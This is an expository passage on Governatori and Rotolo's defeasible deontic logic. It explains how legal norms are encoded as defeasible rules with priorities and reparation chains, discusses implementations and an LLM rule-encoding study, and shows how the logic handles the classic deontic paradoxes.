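# Governatori and Rotolo's defeasible deontic logic: foundations and key features

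## Norms as rules that can be defeated

Defeasible deontic logic is a formal system for working out what a law, contract or other code requires, forbids and permits in a given case. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo developed it with several co-authors from the early 2000s. It belongs to deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition. The user writes each norm as one or more if-then rules and adds the facts of the case. The logic then derives the obligations and permissions in force, with a proof of each. The rules are defeasible, which means that each supports its conclusion only as long as every opposing rule is defeated.

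Much of the field builds on standard deontic logic or reacts against it. That system has a single basic operator, O, for "it is obligatory that". As *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) sets out, permission, Pφ, is an abbreviation for ¬O¬φ, and prohibition, Fφ, for O¬φ. The system is the modal logic KD. A statement is obligatory when it is true in every ideal world, and axiom D ensures that Oφ and O¬φ never both hold.

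Real codes fit this scheme badly, partly because their norms have exceptions. Suppose a traffic code requires vehicles to stop at a red light but permits emergency vehicles not to. Written as ordinary conditionals, the two norms imply both O stop and P¬stop for an ambulance at a red light. But P¬stop abbreviates ¬O stop, so the norms contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Adding "unless it is an emergency" to the first norm removes the contradiction, but then someone must rewrite the norm whenever the legislature adds an exception, and anyone applying it must first establish that none of the listed exceptions holds. Drafters tend to state a general norm and list the exceptions separately. For instance, section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids people to engage in credit activity without a licence and then lists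 cases in which they may.

Violation is the other difficulty. *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity* (Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo, 2022) starts from the observation that norms, unlike most constraints, can be violated, and that legal codes contain provisions that take effect when this happens. Standard deontic logic can express the breach, since Oq and ¬q are consistent in it. It handles what ought to happen next much less well, because the breach never occurred in its ideal worlds. Most of the contrary-to-duty paradoxes arise from this limitation.

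Governatori and Rotolo's answer combines two older pieces of work. One is defeasible logic, a general system for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. In *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming*, Antoniou, Billington, Governatori and Maher, who did much to develop the system, credit Donald Nute with introducing logics of this kind. The other is Governatori and Rotolo's own logic of violations, which supplies reparation chains, a notation for duties that each take effect when the one before is broken. The rest of this section describes the proof machinery, which comes from defeasible logic.

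### Facts, rules and priorities

A theory in the logic is a triple D = (F, R, >), where F is a set of facts that nobody disputes in the case at hand, R is a set of rules, and > is a superiority relation that lists which rules beat which others when their conclusions conflict. A theory represents a whole normative system together with a situation to apply it to.

Rules differ in the kind of conclusion they support. A constitutive rule defines a term or establishes an institutional fact. For example, *person, age < 18y ⇒ minor* makes anyone under eighteen a minor for the purposes of the code. A prescriptive rule, written with the arrow ⇒O, establishes an obligation, and a permissive rule, written with ⇒P, establishes a permission. The operator is part of the arrow, so *Order ⇒O Pay* yields O Pay once there is an order. Other rules can then have O Pay among their conditions, so one norm can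 depend on another.

Rules also differ in strength. A strict rule, written →, works like a conditional in classical logic, so its conclusion holds whenever its conditions do. A defeasible rule, written ⇒, does not establish its conclusion if an applicable rule for the opposite conclusion is undefeated. A defeater, written ⇝, can block the opposite conclusion but cannot establish its own. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, give the example of a premium customer who places a special order. A defeater with those two conditions and the head ¬PayBy7Days removes the customer's duty to pay within seven days without creating a duty to pay late. Their formal definitions omit strict rules for simplicity, as does the account below.

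Whoever encodes the norms has to supply the superiority relation as a list of pairs of rules, because the logic does not compute it. The pairs might come from a legal maxim, such as the one that prefers the more specific norm, or from the wording of an exception.

What counts as a conflict depends on the operator. Two constitutive rules for *minor* and ¬*minor* conflict because both describe how things are. An obligation does not describe how things are, so O is non-reflexive (Oq does not imply q). If the facts include an order and the customer's failure to pay, the theory contains ¬Pay and proves O Pay without contradiction, and the customer has violated a norm. If the two contradicted each other, every breach would either remove the obligation or make the theory inconsistent, and no provision about penalties could ever apply. A rule for Oq conflicts only with rules that would make ~q obligatory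 or permitted, and with defeaters for ~q.

### Proving an obligation

A proof is a finite sequence of lines, each a literal with a proof tag. The line +∂O q means that q is provable as an obligation, and −∂O q means that q is demonstrably not provable as one. Permissions have the corresponding tags +∂P and −∂P. The symbol ∂ marks a defeasible conclusion, while Δ marks one that rests only on facts and strict rules.

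Whether a new line can be added to a proof depends on which rules are applicable at that point. In the 2012 definitions, a rule is applicable when every plain literal among its conditions is a fact and earlier lines have settled every deontic condition, with +∂O p for Op and −∂O p for ¬Op. If the theory also has constitutive rules, a plain literal can be proved instead of being given as a fact. A rule is discarded when at least one condition demonstrably fails. For literals further along a reparation chain, there is an extra requirement about earlier violations.

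The search for an obligation resembles an argument between two parties. Someone puts forward a rule for q, then collects every rule for ~q, and then rebuts each of them, by showing either that it does not apply or that a stronger rule beats it. In full, +∂O q may be the next line of a proof if Oq is a fact, or if all of the following hold:

- O~q, ¬Oq and P~q are not among the facts;
- some prescriptive rule for q is applicable;
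- every rule s for ~q is open to rebuttal, in that
  - s is discarded, or
  - s is prescriptive and some applicable rule t for q, of any type, has t > s, or
  - s is permissive or a defeater and some applicable prescriptive rule t for q has t > s.

The last two cases differ because permissions do not conflict with one another. A permission to stop and a permission not to stop can both hold, so a rule must require stopping, not merely permit it, to counter a rule that permits not stopping.

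The rebutting rule t need not be the rule that supports q. For example, rules a and b might each oblige a firm to keep a record, while rules c and d each oblige it to destroy the record, with a > c and b > d. If all four apply, the firm must keep the record because a overrides c and b overrides d, even though neither a nor b overrides both opposing rules. Governatori and colleagues describe rules like a and b as a team. This suits law, where several provisions may support the same conclusion and each may override a different objection.

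The condition for −∂O q is the strong negation of the condition for +∂O q, formed by swapping "some" with "every", "and" with "or", "applicable" with "discarded", and plus tags with minus tags. So q fails as an obligation if Oq is not a fact and at least one of three conditions holds: the facts exclude the obligation, every prescriptive rule for q is discarded, or there is an applicable rule for ~q that no applicable rule of the right type beats.

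So −∂O q records a completed search for a proof that failed, which is more than the mere lack of a proof. Some theories yield neither +∂O nor −∂O for a given literal. For example, if a theory's only rule is O¬p ⇒O ¬p, applying the rule requires already having +∂O ¬p, and discarding it requires already having −∂O ¬p, so neither can be derived.

### The ambulance at the red light

The traffic code from the beginning of the section, which comes from the 2022 paper, now looks like this:

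r1: vehicle, redLight ⇒O stop

r2: emergency, redLight ⇒P ¬stop

For an ordinary car at a red light, the facts are *vehicle* and *redLight*. Rule r1 is applicable, and r2, the only rule for ¬stop, is discarded because *emergency* is not a fact. Every condition for +∂O stop is therefore met. If the driver goes through the light, ¬stop becomes a fact, but O stop still holds.

If the facts also include *emergency* and the theory contains r2 > r1, both rules are applicable, but r1 does not establish O stop. Rule r1 supports O stop, and r2 opposes it. Because r2 is permissive, only an applicable prescriptive rule for stopping could beat it. The only such rule is r1, which does not beat r2. This shows that O stop cannot be defeasibly proved, so the proof can record −∂O stop.

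To prove P¬stop, we use the condition for +∂P, which resembles the one for obligation, except that only prescriptive rules count as attackers and any type of rule may defeat them. Rule r2 supports the permission, and r1 is the only attacker. Since r2 > r1, r2 defeats r1 and the proof can add +∂P ¬stop. The ambulance has no duty to stop and has an explicit permission to drive on.

Without any priority between the rules, r2 still blocks the duty to stop because r1 does not beat it, so −∂O stop follows as before. But r1 now also blocks the permission, because r2 does not beat r1 either, so −∂P ¬stop follows too. The logic is sceptical because it draws neither of two conflicting conclusions when the code gives no way of choosing between them.

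| Facts | Priority | O stop | P¬stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle, redLight | any | proved | refuted |
| vehicle, redLight, emergency | r2 > r1 | refuted | proved |
| vehicle, redLight, emergency | none | refuted | refuted |
| vehicle, redLight, emergency | r1 > r2 | proved | refuted |

The duty to stop disappears in both middle rows. The priority r2 > r1 adds only the explicit permission, and how much this matters depends on the difference between weak and strong permission. Stopping is not forbidden in any row, since no rule supports O¬stop.

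### Why the conclusions never clash

Governatori and colleagues proved in 2012 that no literal can be derived as both obligatory and forbidden if the superiority relation is acyclic, meaning that no chain of superiority leads from a rule back to itself. The facts must also be free of conflicts, such as Oq together with either O~q or P~q.

If one of the two obligations is itself a fact, the first item in the proof condition excludes the other. Suppose instead that a theory proved both Oq and O~q from rules. Some applicable rule then supports q. That rule attacks ~q, so the proof of O~q needs a stronger applicable rule for ~q. This stronger rule attacks q, so the proof of Oq needs a still stronger rule for q, and so on. Because a theory has only finitely many rules, the sequence must eventually return to an earlier one. The relation > then contains a cycle, which the first condition excludes.

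Similar reasoning shows that if Oq is provable, then −∂O ~q and −∂P ~q also hold, so nobody has both a duty and an explicit permission to do the opposite. But Pq and P~q can both hold, as they should.

The guarantee of consistency covers only conclusions that are each other's negation. If a code obliges a clerk to be in the courtroom at nine and also to be in the archive at nine, neither literal negates the other, so the logic will prove both duties unless whoever encodes the norms adds rules that connect the two. When conflicting rules are unranked, the logic stays consistent by withholding the contested conclusions, which leaves the conflict unresolved. That may be the right signal to a lawyer that the code needs interpretation, but someone still has to interpret it.

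### Why the computation is fast

The same paper includes an algorithm that computes everything a finite theory proves and refutes, in time proportional to the theory's size, measured as the number of occurrences of literals plus the number of rules. The algorithm extends one from Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, which was designed for defeasible logic without deontic operators.

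The algorithm shrinks the theory each time it reaches a conclusion. It begins with the facts, strikes them out of the conditions of every rule, and deletes rules whose conditions contradict them. Then it goes through the remaining obligations and permissions. If no rule supports Oq, it records −∂O q, deletes every rule that has Oq as a condition, and strikes ¬Oq out of the others. If a prescriptive rule for q has no conditions left, and rules for q defeat all the rules for ~q, it records +∂O q and simplifies the theory accordingly. It repeats these passes until one produces no new conclusions.

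In the ambulance example, the algorithm removes the three facts from the rules, leaving r1 as ⇒O stop and r2 as ⇒P ¬stop, both without conditions. It records −∂O stop because r2 > r1 and no rule defeats r2. It also records +∂P ¬stop, since r1 was the only rule attacking r2.

The algorithm works only if each simplification leaves the set of conclusions unchanged and the total effort stays low. A series of lemmas establishes the first condition, one operation at a time. For the second, the paper argues that each step removes whatever it processes, so the total work cannot exceed the initial number of occurrences of literals. A rough estimate that ignores these removals gives quadratic time, because the algorithm may have to search the whole theory for each literal.

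The measure of size leaves out the pairs in the superiority relation, which can outnumber the rules. The algorithm stores these pairs in hash tables, and the analysis counts each lookup as taking constant time. The result also covers only propositional theories, so a norm about any customer or any vehicle must be copied for each individual before the algorithm can start. This can make the theory much larger than the text of the code. Linear time is still unusual for a logic with exceptions, and it is one of the main reasons Governatori and Rotolo give for building on defeasible logic.

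### Software and translation

Governatori (2024), in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, implemented the logic in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for minimal sets of literals that satisfy a list of rules. Calegari and colleagues point out in *Defeasible Systems in Legal Reasoning* that the standard input format for such solvers has no preferences over rules. A programmer who uses it directly therefore has to write each exception into the rule it limits. Governatori's implementation is a meta-program, which treats the rules of another logic as its data. He evaluated its performance against a recent set of benchmarks.

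Writing the rules remains slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, give an anecdotal estimate that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. They tested whether large language models could write the rules for the complaint-handling part of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. They split the text into short passages and tested eight models on 22 of them. The models, all since superseded, included GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Some runs used a prompt with step-by-step instructions and three worked examples, some used versions of GPT-4o trained further on 44 other passages, and some divided the work between two models. They compared the results with an expert encoding of 52 rules.

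A fine-tuned GPT-4o best balanced precision and recall. It produced 45 rules, 36 of which matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion (80% precision, 69% recall). With the prompt alone, o3 also matched 36 but produced 57 rules. In the comparison with the expert encoding, no model confused an obligation with a permission or a prohibition. Inconsistent vocabulary was a bigger problem, because models gave the same condition different names in different passages, which prevents related rules from connecting. The study left out the superiority relation because the chosen text offered few occasions for it, so the figures don't measure whether a model can rank conflicting norms.

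An expert encoding is itself an unreliable standard. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into the logic. They agreed on about 3% of the rules, even when the rules were compared by meaning rather than wording. After they settled on a common list of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%.

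## Kinds of obligation and what follows a violation

Governatori and his co-authors classify obligations by features such as when they begin and end and whether they persist after a missed deadline. A proof that a customer must pay does not establish these details, including whether the customer still owes the money after the deadline. To represent the duties that arise from a breach, they use the reparation chains of the logic of violations.

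### When a breach occurs

The classification needs a timeline, a sequence of separate moments numbered from zero. Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn, in *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, attach two sets to each moment n. State(n) contains everything true at n, and Force(n) contains the content of every obligation in force at n. Governatori (2013), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, illustrates the main types from the complaint-handling rules of Australia's telecommunications code:

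- A punctual obligation is in force at a single moment n, and a breach occurs if its content is not in State(n). A supplier must acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by phone.
- An achievement obligation is in force from n to a later moment m, and its content has to hold at least once. A breach occurs if the content is in none of the sets from State(n) to State(m). A supplier has two working days to acknowledge a complaint that arrives by email.
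- A maintenance obligation is also in force from n to m, but its content has to hold throughout, so one moment without it is a breach. A supplier must not take credit management action over a disputed amount while it knows that the complaint is unresolved and under investigation.

Nobody can establish that an achievement obligation has been breached until its deadline has passed. A breach of a maintenance obligation can be detected immediately, so the end date only marks when the duty stops, and some of these duties never stop.

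Bearers can meet some achievement obligations in advance. Governatori calls these preemptive. His example is clause 54 of Australia's Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006, which in some cases requires a report on a movement of cash at any time before the movement takes place. He treats the duty as in force when the movement occurs, so the report has to come first. The test for a preemptive obligation therefore covers every moment up to m, including those before n. The duty to acknowledge an emailed complaint is non-preemptive, because the complaint has to arrive before anyone can acknowledge it.

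A perdurant obligation remains in force after it is violated. The telecommunications code requires suppliers to acknowledge complaints within set time limits, and a supplier that misses the limit has committed a breach and still has to acknowledge the complaint. A caterer who fails to appear at a wedding may owe damages but no longer has to provide the dinner, so that duty is non-perdurant. In the formal definition, a perdurant obligation is in force from n to m with a deadline d in between, and a breach occurs if its content has not held by d. The definition sets no earliest moment for compliance, so as written, an acknowledgement made before the complaint would count. The duty to acknowledge is non-preemptive, so it needs n as a lower limit.

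### Adding time to the logic

The basic language cannot express any of these distinctions because it does not represent moments in time. The deadline in a literal such as PayBy7days appears only in the literal's name, which has no effect on the proof conditions. The logic also continues to prove an obligation when the facts show a breach, whether or not the duty is perdurant in law.

Governatori's 2013 paper takes the missing order from business processes. A trace is one possible run of a process, listed task by task, and each task takes the place of a moment on the timeline. Analysts annotate each task with what is true after it, and a program called Regorous checks the traces against the obligations in force. Hashmi and colleagues instead use event calculus, a logic for tracking how events switch properties on and off. In its standard form, a property begins to hold at the moment after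 the event that starts it. But the duty to remove one's shoes on entering a mosque begins immediately, and some other duties begin after a longer delay, so Hashmi and colleagues add triggers with an explicit delay, which may be zero. Governatori and Rotolo also added time to the logic of violations itself, first in *Justice Delayed Is Justice Denied* (2011) and then in *Time and compensation mechanisms in checking legal compliance* (2019), so that it could handle several types of obligation together with chains of reparations.

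Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) propose a more recent alternative, DeoTEL, in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*. They note that temporal versions of defeasible logic reason about particular time points or intervals, lack operators such as "until", and have no implemented theorem prover. DeoTEL builds on the theory behind temporal answer set programming. Its main device is the repeater, an atom that produces a given formula at each moment and copies itself to the next one until a stopping condition holds or another norm cancels it.

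Their example is a set of pandemic rules. Anyone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative. The repeater for this maintenance obligation produces a new duty to quarantine at every moment, even after a violation. Someone who tests positive while in quarantine must also report it before testing negative. For this achievement obligation, the repeater produces the duty only when the person reports or when the negative test arrives, whichever comes first. The person therefore fulfils or violates it exactly once, so breaches can be counted. Another rule cancels both duties if the lockdown ends, and a further one imposes a fine for breaking quarantine, payable by the end of the month.

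This expressive power makes reasoning computationally harder. Deciding whether a DeoTEL theory has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the theory. A restricted fragment that still covers all the paper's examples is PSPACE-complete, which is better but still far from the linear time of defeasible deontic logic without a timeline. Soldà and colleagues show how to translate their theories for existing solvers, but they too leave the implementation for later.

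### A breach as a special exception

The basic language can represent what follows a violation. Governatori and Rotolo introduced this feature in *Logic of Violations* (2006), where they argue that a contrary-to-duty norm is a special kind of exception to the norm whose violation triggers it.

Governatori and Rotolo treat the duty that follows a violation as an exception only in the sense that the code provides a second, less good way to reach an acceptable position. On their view, this later duty neither cancels nor overrides the primary one. They accept that an exception normally removes a duty. An emergency, for example, releases an ambulance from stopping at a red light, whereas a driver who simply runs the light had to stop all along. Governatori and Rotolo find support in the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who described legal obligations as norms stipulating sanctions, and the logician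 A.R. Anderson, who analysed "ought" as a duty to do something or repair the failure through a sanction.

They then derive the chain from the form that exceptions usually take. Suppose a contract requires payment within seven days of an invoice, and requires payment with 5% interest if the customer misses that date:

Invoice ⇒ PayBy7days

Invoice, ¬PayBy7days ⇒ Pay5%Interest

The second norm looks like an exception because it adds a condition to the first and reaches a different result. A standard rule for negation allows a formula to move to the other side of the arrow if its negation is added or removed. Moving ¬PayBy7days to the right leaves *Invoice* as the only condition, with PayBy7days and Pay5%Interest, in that order, as the consequent. In classical logic, this list means "or". Governatori and Rotolo instead treat the list as ordered and write it with the operator ⊗.

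The introduction rule merges two norms of this kind. In its simplified form, with Γ and Δ standing for sets of conditions, it runs:

from "Γ makes A obligatory" and "Δ with ¬A makes C obligatory", infer "Γ, Δ make A ⊗ C obligatory".

For the contract, Γ is the invoice, A is payment within seven days and C is payment with 5% interest. The rule can be applied repeatedly, so adding a third norm that requires 10% interest from anyone who has missed both earlier payments gives the chain PayBy7days ⊗ Pay5%Interest ⊗ Pay10%Interest. The chain makes the original norms redundant as long as it covers every case they covered. If the interest clause applied only to business customers, the chain would too, and the plain duty to pay on time would have to stay in the code for everyone else.

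Order matters because each duty applies only if those before it have been violated. If the first two elements were reversed, every customer would have to pay interest, and paying on time would be the remedy for not paying interest. A literal that appears twice in a chain also counts only at its first position, because the second applies only once the bearer has already failed to do it. The chain A ⊗ ¬A imposes no requirement, since breaking the first duty satisfies the second.

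Classical notation easily obscures the difference between ⊗ and "or". The natural translation of A ⊗ C is "A, or if not A then C", which is classically equivalent to "A or C". But someone who does only C complies with "A or C", whereas under A ⊗ C they have violated the duty to do A. The 2006 system has no "or" operator, so Governatori and Rotolo represent a free choice between two acts by deriving both A ⊗ C and C ⊗ A, which makes each act repair the omission of the other. Their example is a boy who eats the cake meant for guests and whose mother tells him to buy another or apologise.

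Two norms can also attach different reparations to the same breach. If A ⊗ B and A ⊗ D both hold, a person who fails to do A has to do both B and D. If the second reparation is ¬B instead of D, no one can carry out both, and the rule for eliminating ⊗ removes them and leaves only A.

### Ideal, sub-ideal and non-ideal situations

The chain allows three verdicts on a situation. A situation is ideal with respect to a norm if the norm does not apply or the bearer complies with its primary obligation. It is sub-ideal if the bearer violates the primary obligation but carries out a reparation, and non-ideal if the bearer violates every element of the chain. For a whole code, a situation is non-ideal if it is non-ideal with respect to any norm, and otherwise sub-ideal if it is sub-ideal with respect to any norm.

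These verdicts depend on merging the norms first. Suppose one norm makes A obligatory, another makes B obligatory if A fails, and a person does B but not A. If the norms are judged separately, the first has no reparation, so the situation is non-ideal. Once the introduction rule has produced A ⊗ B and the redundant originals have been removed, the situation is sub-ideal. Governatori and Rotolo regard the second verdict as correct because they hold that a norm's meaning depends on the system it belongs to, so they define the verdicts for the fully merged code. All merging has to come before any deletion, because a norm that looks redundant may still be needed to produce another chain.

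### When a later duty takes effect

In defeasible deontic logic, the chain becomes the head of a prescriptive rule. The rule applies to its first literal whenever its conditions hold. It applies to its nth literal only if those conditions hold, each of the n − 1 earlier literals has already been proved as an obligation, and each of those obligations counts as violated. Whether the nth obligation holds then depends on the usual comparison with opposing rules.

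A reparation arises only if the earlier obligations in the chain are in force, so it cannot arise without a breach. In Section 1's example, a premium customer with a special order has no duty to pay within seven days, so the chain imposes no interest if they pay later. A separate rule ¬PayBy7days ⇒O Pay5%Interest would charge this customer interest because its only condition is that they did not pay within seven days.

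The definition of a violation changed between two versions of the logic. In 2012, Governatori and colleagues counted an obligation as violated if its content is not among the facts or its opposite is. If the facts are consistent, the second alternative is redundant, so an obligation is violated whenever its content is missing from the facts. In 2022, Governatori and colleagues required a proof of the opposite. If the facts do not show whether the customer paid, the obligation to pay interest follows under the 2012 condition but not under the 2022 one. In legal terms, the change shifts the burden of proof from the customer, who had to show that the money arrived, to the supplier, who has to show that it did not.

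The later logic can reproduce the earlier allocation with a constitutive rule that presumes non-payment. A recorded payment would defeat this presumption. The 2022 condition is therefore more flexible, but it requires an extra rule wherever a lack of evidence of compliance should count as a breach.

### A late payment, step by step

The contract is now a single rule:

Invoice ⇒O PayBy7days ⊗ Pay5%Interest ⊗ Pay10%Interest

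Suppose a customer receives an invoice for $1,000 on 1 March, due by 8 March. The rule gives no date for the second payment, so assume the contract allows until 15 March to pay $1,050, after which the customer owes $1,100. The customer misses both dates and pays $1,100 on 20 March. Since the logic doesn't track time, someone has to add the new facts and run it again at each stage. Under the 2022 condition, the results are as follows.

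| Date | Fact added | Obligations proved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Invoice | PayBy7days |
| 9 March | ¬PayBy7days | PayBy7days, Pay5%Interest |
| 16 March | ¬Pay5%Interest | PayBy7days, Pay5%Interest, Pay10%Interest |
| 20 March | Pay10%Interest | the same three |

On 20 March the customer has violated two obligations and fulfilled the third, so the situation is sub-ideal. If the customer had never paid, the situation would have been non-ideal.

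On 3 March, the 2012 condition already treats the duties to pay within seven days and to pay 5% interest as violated, because the facts don't yet include a payment. The logic therefore proves all three obligations five days before the first is due. The condition works only on a complete record drawn up after the deadlines have passed.

Governatori and colleagues compare the chain with three separate rules. The first requires payment within seven days. The second requires 5% interest if the first obligation holds and the customer has not met it, and the third requires 10% interest if the same is true of the second obligation. Given the same facts, the three rules yield the same obligations as the chain but a different verdict on compliance. Under the separate rules, the customer has broken two norms and kept one, so the case as a whole is non-compliant. The chain is a single norm, and the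 customer has complied with it, though to a lower degree than by paying on time. Governatori and colleagues prefer the chain because they think a lawyer would regard this customer as compliant.

That answer depends on how reparation is defined. Under Governatori's 2013 definition, a reparation makes amends if the bearer carries it out, or violates it and then repairs that violation, so the $1,100 repairs everything. He also offers a stricter version without the second possibility, under which a customer who skips the 5% payment can no longer make amends by paying 10%.

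### Whether a penalty becomes a price

A customer might conclude that the supplier is offering three payment dates at three prices. If paying $1,100 in late March counts as compliance, it is hard to see why ignoring the first deadline was wrong. Some of Governatori and Rotolo's wording suggests this reading. They describe the norm, from the point of view of the person it binds, as "do x or you will be sanctioned", and say that even the second option can be acceptable.

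They answer that the options differ in their degree of ideality. The primary obligation stays in force, the late payer has violated it, and the reparation only limits how bad the resulting situation is. The logic preserves this difference because O PayBy7days remains provable after a late payment. If the supplier were selling extra time, the right encoding would be a stronger permissive rule that lets customers settle later if they pay a fee. These customers would then have no duty to pay within seven days, so paying later would not be a violation.

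The answer is less convincing about degrees of violation. The 2006 definitions distinguish only three classes, so paying $1,050 and paying $1,100 are both sub-ideal. Governatori and Rotolo suggest adding a numerical degree, modelled on a logic of ordered disjunction, but leave the details to future work. A literal's position in its chain would be an obvious measure. It could rank the two payments, but it could not compare a late fee under one norm with a prison sentence under another.

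The introduction rule also treats every duty that arises from a breach as a reparation of it. Suppose a company must keep customer data secure and must notify the regulator if it fails to. The rule merges the two duties into a chain, so a company that leaks the data and sends the notice is in a sub-ideal situation, as if the notice had compensated for the leak. Governatori's 2013 paper distinguishes reparations that specify a less ideal alternative from those that impose a sanction, such as requiring a contributor to the YAWL software project who breaches a warranty to indemnify the project's foundation. But carrying out either kind of reparation restores compliance.

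The 2012 paper leaves open whether chains are written by hand or inferred, so the person encoding the norms has some control. However, it encodes section 29 of the credit act as a chain, in which a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units repairs the offence of unlicensed credit activity. An unlicensed lender who pays the penalty would therefore have complied to a lower degree, although the section also provides for up to two years in prison. That result suits late-payment interest much better than a criminal offence. Writing the penalty as a separate, unmerged rule would keep the lender liable to pay without treating the payment as compliance.

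## How the logic answers the deontic paradoxes

Deontic logicians test their systems on short puzzles they usually call paradoxes. Each consists of a few norms that seem consistent in ordinary language but lead standard deontic logic to a contradiction or to a duty nobody would accept. In 2006 Governatori and Rotolo applied their reparation chains to four puzzles about violated duties. A fifth puzzle, pragmatic oddity, needed a new proof condition, which they revised with Silvano Colombo Tosatto in 2022.

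### Chisholm's paradox

Roderick Chisholm published the oldest of the five in 1963. The usual version concerns a man called Jones:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- Jones does not go.

*Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) points out that the four statements seem compatible. Let h stand for going to help and i for informing the neighbours. *Modeling (Deontic) Modal Operators With the s(CASP) Goal-directed Predicated Answer Set Programming* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard translation as Oh, O(h → i), ¬h → O¬i and ¬h. The first two imply Oi, because h and h → i both hold in every ideal world. The last two imply O¬i, and axiom D rules out having both Oi and O¬i.

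Other translations avoid the contradiction but make one of the norms redundant. If the second statement is written as h → Oi, to match the form of the third, it follows from ¬h. If the third is written as O(¬h → ¬i), to match the form of the second, it follows from Oh.

Governatori and Rotolo merge the first and third norms. One makes h obligatory and the other makes ¬i obligatory if h fails, so the introduction rule produces the chain h ⊗ ¬i. The second norm stays as it is. Applied to the four possible situations, the definitions of ideal, sub-ideal and non-ideal give these verdicts:

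| What Jones does | Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| goes and tells them | {h, i} | ideal |
| goes without telling them | {h, ¬i} | non-ideal |
| stays at home and does not tell them | {¬h, ¬i} | sub-ideal |
| stays at home but tells them he is coming | {¬h, i} | non-ideal |

Once Jones has decided to stay at home, the situation stays sub-ideal only if he doesn't tell his neighbours he is coming, so he ought not to tell them, which is the intended answer. The second row is harder to accept, because going to help without telling them ranks below staying at home without telling them. This is because the norm about telling has no reparation, whereas in the chain silence is a reparation for not going, even though it does nothing for the neighbours.

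Defeasible deontic logic can keep the three norms separate:

r1: ⇒O h

r2: h ⇒O i

r3: ¬h ⇒O ¬i

When ¬h is a fact, Oh follows from r1, which no rule opposes. The logic refutes h and therefore discards r2, which leaves r3 unopposed, so O¬i follows. Jones has violated his duty to go and now has a duty not to tell.

The result changes if the duty to go, rather than the act of going, triggers the second norm:

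r2′: Oh ⇒O i

O h remains provable after Jones stays at home, so r2′ and r3 both apply. Neither has priority over the other, so the logic proves −∂O i and −∂O ¬i. Jones has no duty to tell or not to tell, unless whoever encodes the norms adds r3 > r2′, which restores O ¬i.

There is still a reason to prefer r2′. Before anyone knows what Jones will do, the facts contain neither h nor ¬h, so the logic discards both r2 and r3 and gives him no guidance about telling. Under r2′ he already has a duty to tell. Logicians call it factual detachment when a rule derives a duty from a fact, as r2 does, and deontic detachment when it derives one from another duty, as r2′ does. Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre combine both in one operator in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*. Their conditional obligation takes effect if its condition is true, or if its condition is obligatory and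 nothing shows that this obligation has been violated. Jones would then have a duty to tell until he stays at home and a duty not to tell afterwards. r1, r2′ and r3 give the same result, but only with the added priority.

### Forrester's gentle murder

James Forrester's 1984 paradox adds a logical connection between two acts. Nobody may kill, but anyone who kills ought to kill gently, and Smith kills Jones. The norms are O¬k and k → Og, where k stands for killing and g for killing gently. Smith therefore ought to kill Jones gently. Killing gently implies killing, and in standard deontic logic, whatever an obligatory act implies is also obligatory. So Smith ought to kill Jones, which contradicts O¬k.

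Governatori and Rotolo merge the two norms into ¬k ⊗ g. A gentle killing is then sub-ideal and a brutal one non-ideal, with no contradiction. However, the 2006 language's only operators are negation and ⊗, so it cannot express the premise that killing gently implies killing, and the paradox does not arise without that premise.

They reply that this is not a real problem. They suggest that one can replace g with k in the second norm, which gives the chain ¬k ⊗ k and makes any killing trivially sub-ideal. They add that the situation {k, g} is compatible with the implication from g to k.

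The replacement no longer addresses Forrester's puzzle, because his norm is not "Anyone who kills ought to kill". It also removes the ban on killing, since ¬k ⊗ k imposes no requirement. The point about compatibility is correct, but it shows only that a gentle killing can also be a killing. The defence needs to block the step from a duty to kill gently to a duty to kill. A better defence would be that Governatori and Rotolo's logic has no rule licensing this step, and should not have one.

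The later logic can express the missing premise as a constitutive rule, g ⇒ k. Given the rules ⇒O ¬k and k ⇒O g and the fact k, the logic proves O¬k and Og. It refutes Ok because g ⇒ k is constitutive and no prescriptive rule supports killing.

This is inconvenient in ordinary cases. A duty to put up a white fence normally comes with a duty to put up a fence, but someone has to encode the second duty separately. If someone did the same for Forrester's norms by adding the rule Og ⇒O k, it would conflict with ⇒O ¬k. Without a priority between the two rules, the logic would prove neither duty, so the ban on killing would no longer hold once Smith broke it.

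### The Reykjavik scenario and the Möbius strip

In Belzer's Reykjavik scenario, which alludes to the 1986 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, an official must not tell a secret to either leader, but must tell both if they tell one. In standard deontic logic, telling Reagan creates a duty to tell Gorbachev that contradicts the existing duty not to. With r and g for telling each leader, Governatori and Rotolo derive the chains ¬r ⊗ g and ¬g ⊗ r. Telling both leaders results in a sub-ideal situation and telling only one results in a non-ideal situation, so an official who has told Reagan ought to tell Gorbachev. Separate defeasible rules also give the right advice after the first disclosure if r ⇒O g has priority over ⇒O ¬g, and g ⇒O r has priority over ⇒O ¬r. But after the second disclosure, both prohibitions are defeated, and the official appears to have complied with everything.

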